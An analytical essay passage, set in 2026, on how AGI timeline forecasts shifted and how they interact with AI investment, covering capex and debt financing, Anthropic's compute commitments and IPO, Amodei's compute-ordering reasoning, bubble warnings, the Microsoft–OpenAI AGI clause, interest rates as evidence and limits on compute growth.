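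Patel gives two kinds of reason. The first is evidence from inside the companies, such as METR's study and Anthropic's own estimate that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The second is a comparison with mathematics. Toby Ord had objected that AI proves theorems but shows little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel accepts this but argues that solving well-defined problems is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians value new concepts more than settled conjectures, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter. He adds that much of the progress in AI comes from combining existing ideas, and cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

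The long neglect of backpropagation supports that last point. The analogy is weaker when it comes to testing, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while the only sure test of a training method is to train a large model with it, which takes far more.

Patel still holds his old objection. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says it is "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He now expects companies to automate AI research first, then use that automated research to develop whatever AI still lacks. His new forecast therefore depends on automating only one kind of work at first, and it would fail if research also turned out to require learning on the job.

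Other forecasters revised their estimates at about the same time. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he complains that many of these revisions are overdue, because METR mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If so, the revisions several forecasters made in the same fortnight are weaker evidence than they seem, since they were all reactions to one report.

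Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who corrected the Chinchilla formula, still gives 2040 as his median for full automation. In a November 2026 discussion with Kokotajlo, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Comparing medians exaggerates their disagreement, because a forecaster who thinks AI research will either take off within two years or slow to an ordinary pace can have a late median and still take the possibility of a near-term takeoff very seriously.

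### What people still disagree about

Some of these disputes are about words, but Sarma and colleagues conclude that much disagreement remains even when people share definitions and information. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: whether current approaches can reach AGI, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how quickly its abilities will grow once it does much of the AI research.

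Marcus and the believers disagree about the first question. People who agree completely about capabilities can still disagree about the second. Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about the third. More evidence about today's models won't settle this third question, because the answer depends on whether each improvement makes the next easier or harder to find.

Sarma and colleagues name developments that should make anyone who forecasts a late date for AGI reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's own count, Claude was about halfway to the second in August, although the work it counts Claude as "leading" may not be work that Claude has automated.

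For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

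## How the disagreement moves investment

Forecasts of AGI can affect when it arrives, because they help AI companies raise money. Investors who expect huge returns supply capital, the companies spend much of it on compute, and the extra compute helps produce better models. Better models lead forecasters to expect AGI sooner, which attracts more capital. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. They also think investment is informative, because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". But investors read the forecasts too, so a forecaster who cites their spending as independent support may be counting the same evidence twice.

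The loop can also run backwards, as it did when sponsors cut funding in earlier AI winters. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion. Some lowered their estimates within weeks, although Claude had not become less capable. After a company briefing on its finances and a 6.4% one-day fall in the Nasdaq 100 share index, some were considering $1.1 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

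### Spending, borrowing and commitments

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made capital investments of more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks what they expect to spend over the whole year:

| | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
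| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Including SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, brings the total to as much as $828 billion. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds that several banks expect AI-related investment to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

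Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle can no longer pay for all their investment from their income. In the first nine months of 2026, they invested $556.9 billion, while their operations generated $542.9 billion. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that this had not happened before in data going back to 2011. Much of the rest comes from lenders. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

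AI developers have promised to pay for much of the new capacity. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Earlier estimates ranged from $518 billion to $807 billion because they counted different contracts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that Anthropic would owe about 80% of the $518 billion whether or not it used the capacity.

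In November 2025, Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A few months later, the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. Its revenue had reached a rate of $50 billion a year by October 2026.

Some of this money returns to the companies that invested it. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes how Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, it also raised $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or rent out computing capacity. A supplier that finances its customer is partly paying for its own sales, so those sales overstate demand from outside the industry.

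### Why a believer doesn't buy all the compute

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei gave roughly even odds that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years. By this he means many copies of a model as able as Nobel Prize winners. He was at least 95% sure it would exist within ten years. Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying as much compute as it could.

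Amodei replied that a company has to order data centres one to two years before it can use them. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that trusted the trend would order $1 trillion of compute a year from then on, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract. Amodei described several ways in which this could go wrong:

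| Revenue growth | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion compute bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold in both years | $1 trillion | none |
| Slightly slower | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold in both years | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said that even with $800 billion in revenue, "there's no hedge on earth" that could prevent bankruptcy. A company that orders too little loses sales and research, but it survives. He was also surer about the technology than about how quickly customers would pay for it. He thought trillions in revenue might come one or two years after the geniuses, or conceivably five.

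Patel objected that the owner of such a system would not have to wait for customers, because the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research. He thought Amodei's caution would suit someone who expected trillions in revenue to be ten years away. Amodei rejected that and said he found it hard to see the industry earning less than trillions by 2030. Patel's objection is a good one against anyone who is certain of the date, but Amodei's caution is consistent with his forecast. A company that sees even odds of such a system arriving within three years would be reckless to stake its survival on its arriving within two. Outsiders therefore can't work out a company's AGI forecast from the size of its orders.

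Amodei's reasoning also implies that a large profit can mean a company ordered too little compute. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand falls short, the idle chips go to research and the profit disappears. If demand is higher than expected, less compute is left for research and the profit grows.

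Anthropic's results since then are close to two of Amodei's scenarios. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter and equal to a yearly rate of about $68 billion. Another quarter of 47% growth would bring the yearly rate to about $100 billion, which is the tenfold growth he had been afraid to count on. Mowshowitz had argued in February that revenue projections for OpenAI and Anthropic always came in too low. But growth of 47% a quarter is only about 4.7-fold a year, and Amodei had said that fivefold growth would bankrupt a company whose orders assumed tenfold growth.

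Anthropic has still taken a considerable risk. The $69.8 billion due within a year is slightly more than its yearly revenue at the third quarter's pace. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, so it can pay that amount, but it needs to grow to pay later bills. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that many of its customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice.

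### Warnings of a bubble

Gary Marcus describes the spending as a trillion-dollar bet on scaling. He thinks the models are too unreliable to earn back the money, and that companies with similar models will compete away one another's profits. The second argument would hold even if AI progress never stalled. OpenAI has already cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that more cuts were possible, although it said the earlier cuts had increased usage.

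Michael Burry, an investor who foresaw the 2008 American mortgage crisis, debated the AI boom with the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* Burry was surprised that a chatbot had "kicked off trillions in spending" when people used it mainly for search, cheating at school and coding. He also doubted that analysts understood how much technology companies would have to spend just to replace old equipment. $600 billion of chips costs $100 billion a year if they last six years, but $200 billion if they last three.

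Clark answered that models were improving so fast that anyone who had last tried one in November was badly out of date. He admitted that the evidence on productivity was conflicting. In an Anthropic survey, developers who used Claude reported a 50% boost, but METR's first trial had found that AI slowed programmers down.

Clark's point about progress doesn't refute Burry's point about costs, since faster progress may make today's chips obsolete sooner. But Burry was too dismissive of demand. Hindustan Times reports that the number of organisations spending $100,000 or more a year with Anthropic grew from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 in one year. Much of that growth comes from coding, one of the three uses he had listed.

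The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, takes no position on AGI. It warns that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble more likely to spread. In a typical arrangement, a separate company borrows to build a data centre and a technology company promises to lease it or cover the lenders' losses. The debt then doesn't appear on the technology company's balance sheet. The Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies' debts and commitments of this kind total more than $4 trillion. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) adds that Nvidia's guarantees for other companies have raised fears of a "Bank of Nvidia" underpinning the industry.

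The Bank thinks lower investor expectations of AI revenue could be enough to strain these arrangements. In the stalls of the 1960s and 1980s, funding became scarce after the methods ran into trouble. This time, a shortage of funding could slow progress even while the methods still work.

### Can the spending pay off without AGI?

Believers and many investors reply that the spending can pay off even if AGI never arrives. Anthropic's accounts partly support this. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that, after marketing and reseller fees, the company had about 66 cents of each dollar left for research and other costs.

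Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an estimated $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, about 50% more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. Revenue could grow by that much without AGI if enough companies bought tools for coding and office work. Even then, it would cover the five deals but none of Anthropic's other costs.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the company's prospectus that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. The case for profit without AGI is therefore stronger for the capacity already on order than for the much larger orders that would have to follow.

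The effect on the wider economy is still small. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. The direct effect is small relative to the investment because most of the money buys imported equipment. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". His 0.3% reflects construction, so it doesn't indicate how useful the finished data centres will be.

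### The AGI clause

One major contract used to depend on when AGI arrived. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights only to the technology OpenAI developed before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived, which gave OpenAI a reason to announce it early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the announcement. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Because that test measures only profit, a narrow but very profitable product might count as AGI, even though a machine that could do any job but earned little would not.

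In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI came first, but OpenAI would stop sharing revenue once the panel confirmed AGI. A revision in April 2026 ended that condition too, so OpenAI now makes the payments until 2030, up to a limit, whatever its technology achieves. Greg Brockman could therefore say at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the term no longer had any contractual effect.

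The original clause is evidence that both companies took the possibility of AGI seriously enough to bargain over it. Its removal is only weak evidence about when they expect AGI, because fixed dates are better for both sides than a lawsuit over what "AGI" means, with billions of dollars at stake.

### Interest rates as evidence

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for the market's AGI forecast in interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and both push rates up. A standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after subtracting inflation, is:

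r = ρ + γg

Here ρ measures impatience, g is expected consumption growth, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save, so that belief also raises rates. Real rates were low when Chow and his colleagues wrote, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

Amodei expects that AI could bring economic growth of 10% to 20% a year. Suppose that growth stays at 2% for two years and then rises to 10%, the bottom of his range, with ρ at 1% and γ at 1. The real interest rate on a ten-year loan then depends on how likely investors think this is:

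| Probability that investors give to the boom | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.6% |
| 100% | 9.0% |

Low interest rates are good evidence that most investors are not certain that a boom is coming. They are much weaker evidence that investors don't see a 20% chance of one, because that belief would raise rates by less than one percentage point. Changes in energy prices or government debt could easily hide a rise that small.

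There are also objections to the theory. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which pushes interest rates down. If most of the gains go to a few owners, everyone else has no large future income to borrow against. Investors may also be wrong, and the few who expect AGI soon may control too little money to move global bond markets.

In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how American bonds moved around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates usually fell and stayed lower for weeks, though they should have risen if the releases had convinced investors that a boom was coming. But there were few releases, and other news also moves bond prices.

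Rates have since risen. The Bank of England reports that government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several rich countries, and that AI investment may be adding to the upward pressure on real rates. It also cites energy prices and worries about public debt. In its account, AI adds to the pressure because companies are competing for capital to build data centres. That competition would raise rates even if lenders expected AI to be no more than a profitable software business.

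### Why many forecasts depend on this decade

Compute can't keep growing at its recent rate for long. Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this figure was tripling each year. He put the cost at $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt. The last two rows continue his trend:

| Year | New capacity | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
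| 2026 | 10–15 gigawatts | $100–225 billion |
| 2027 | 30–40 gigawatts | $300–600 billion |
| 2028 | 100 gigawatts | $1–1.5 trillion |
| 2029 | 300 gigawatts | $3–4.5 trillion |
| 2030 | 900 gigawatts | $9–13.5 trillion |
| 2032 | 8,100 gigawatts | $81–122 trillion |

The capacity added in 2029 alone would need more than half as much electricity as the United States now uses on average. By 2032, one year's additions would cost about as much as the world produces in a year. Amodei accepts that the economy will eventually cap the growth of compute, since he doesn't expect the economy to triple each year.

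Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, a jump roughly as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It found that electricity and the supply of advanced chips were the tightest constraints. Supply already causes delays. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

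If spending stopped rising in 2030, growth in computing power would depend much more on better chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys increases by about 30% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute would take almost nine years, compared with about 20 months at the recent pace of fourfold a year.

This is why Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of "this decade or bust". The base-rate calculation that counts factors of ten in compute gave AGI about a 22% chance within ten years if compute kept growing fourfold a year. If that growth lasts only until the end of 2030 and then drops to 30% a year, the chance falls to about 13%, and about four fifths of that chance comes before the slowdown. A believer who relies on compute should therefore move the forecast back by much more than a year if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030.

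Better algorithms could keep progress going, since they have recently cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. AI that does AI research might speed this up. But researchers test new algorithms by training models, so slower growth in compute would probably slow their work too. A slowdown in the 2030s would not necessarily prove skeptics right that the methods had failed, because the limits Epoch AI describes would slow progress even if each additional chip were as useful as before.
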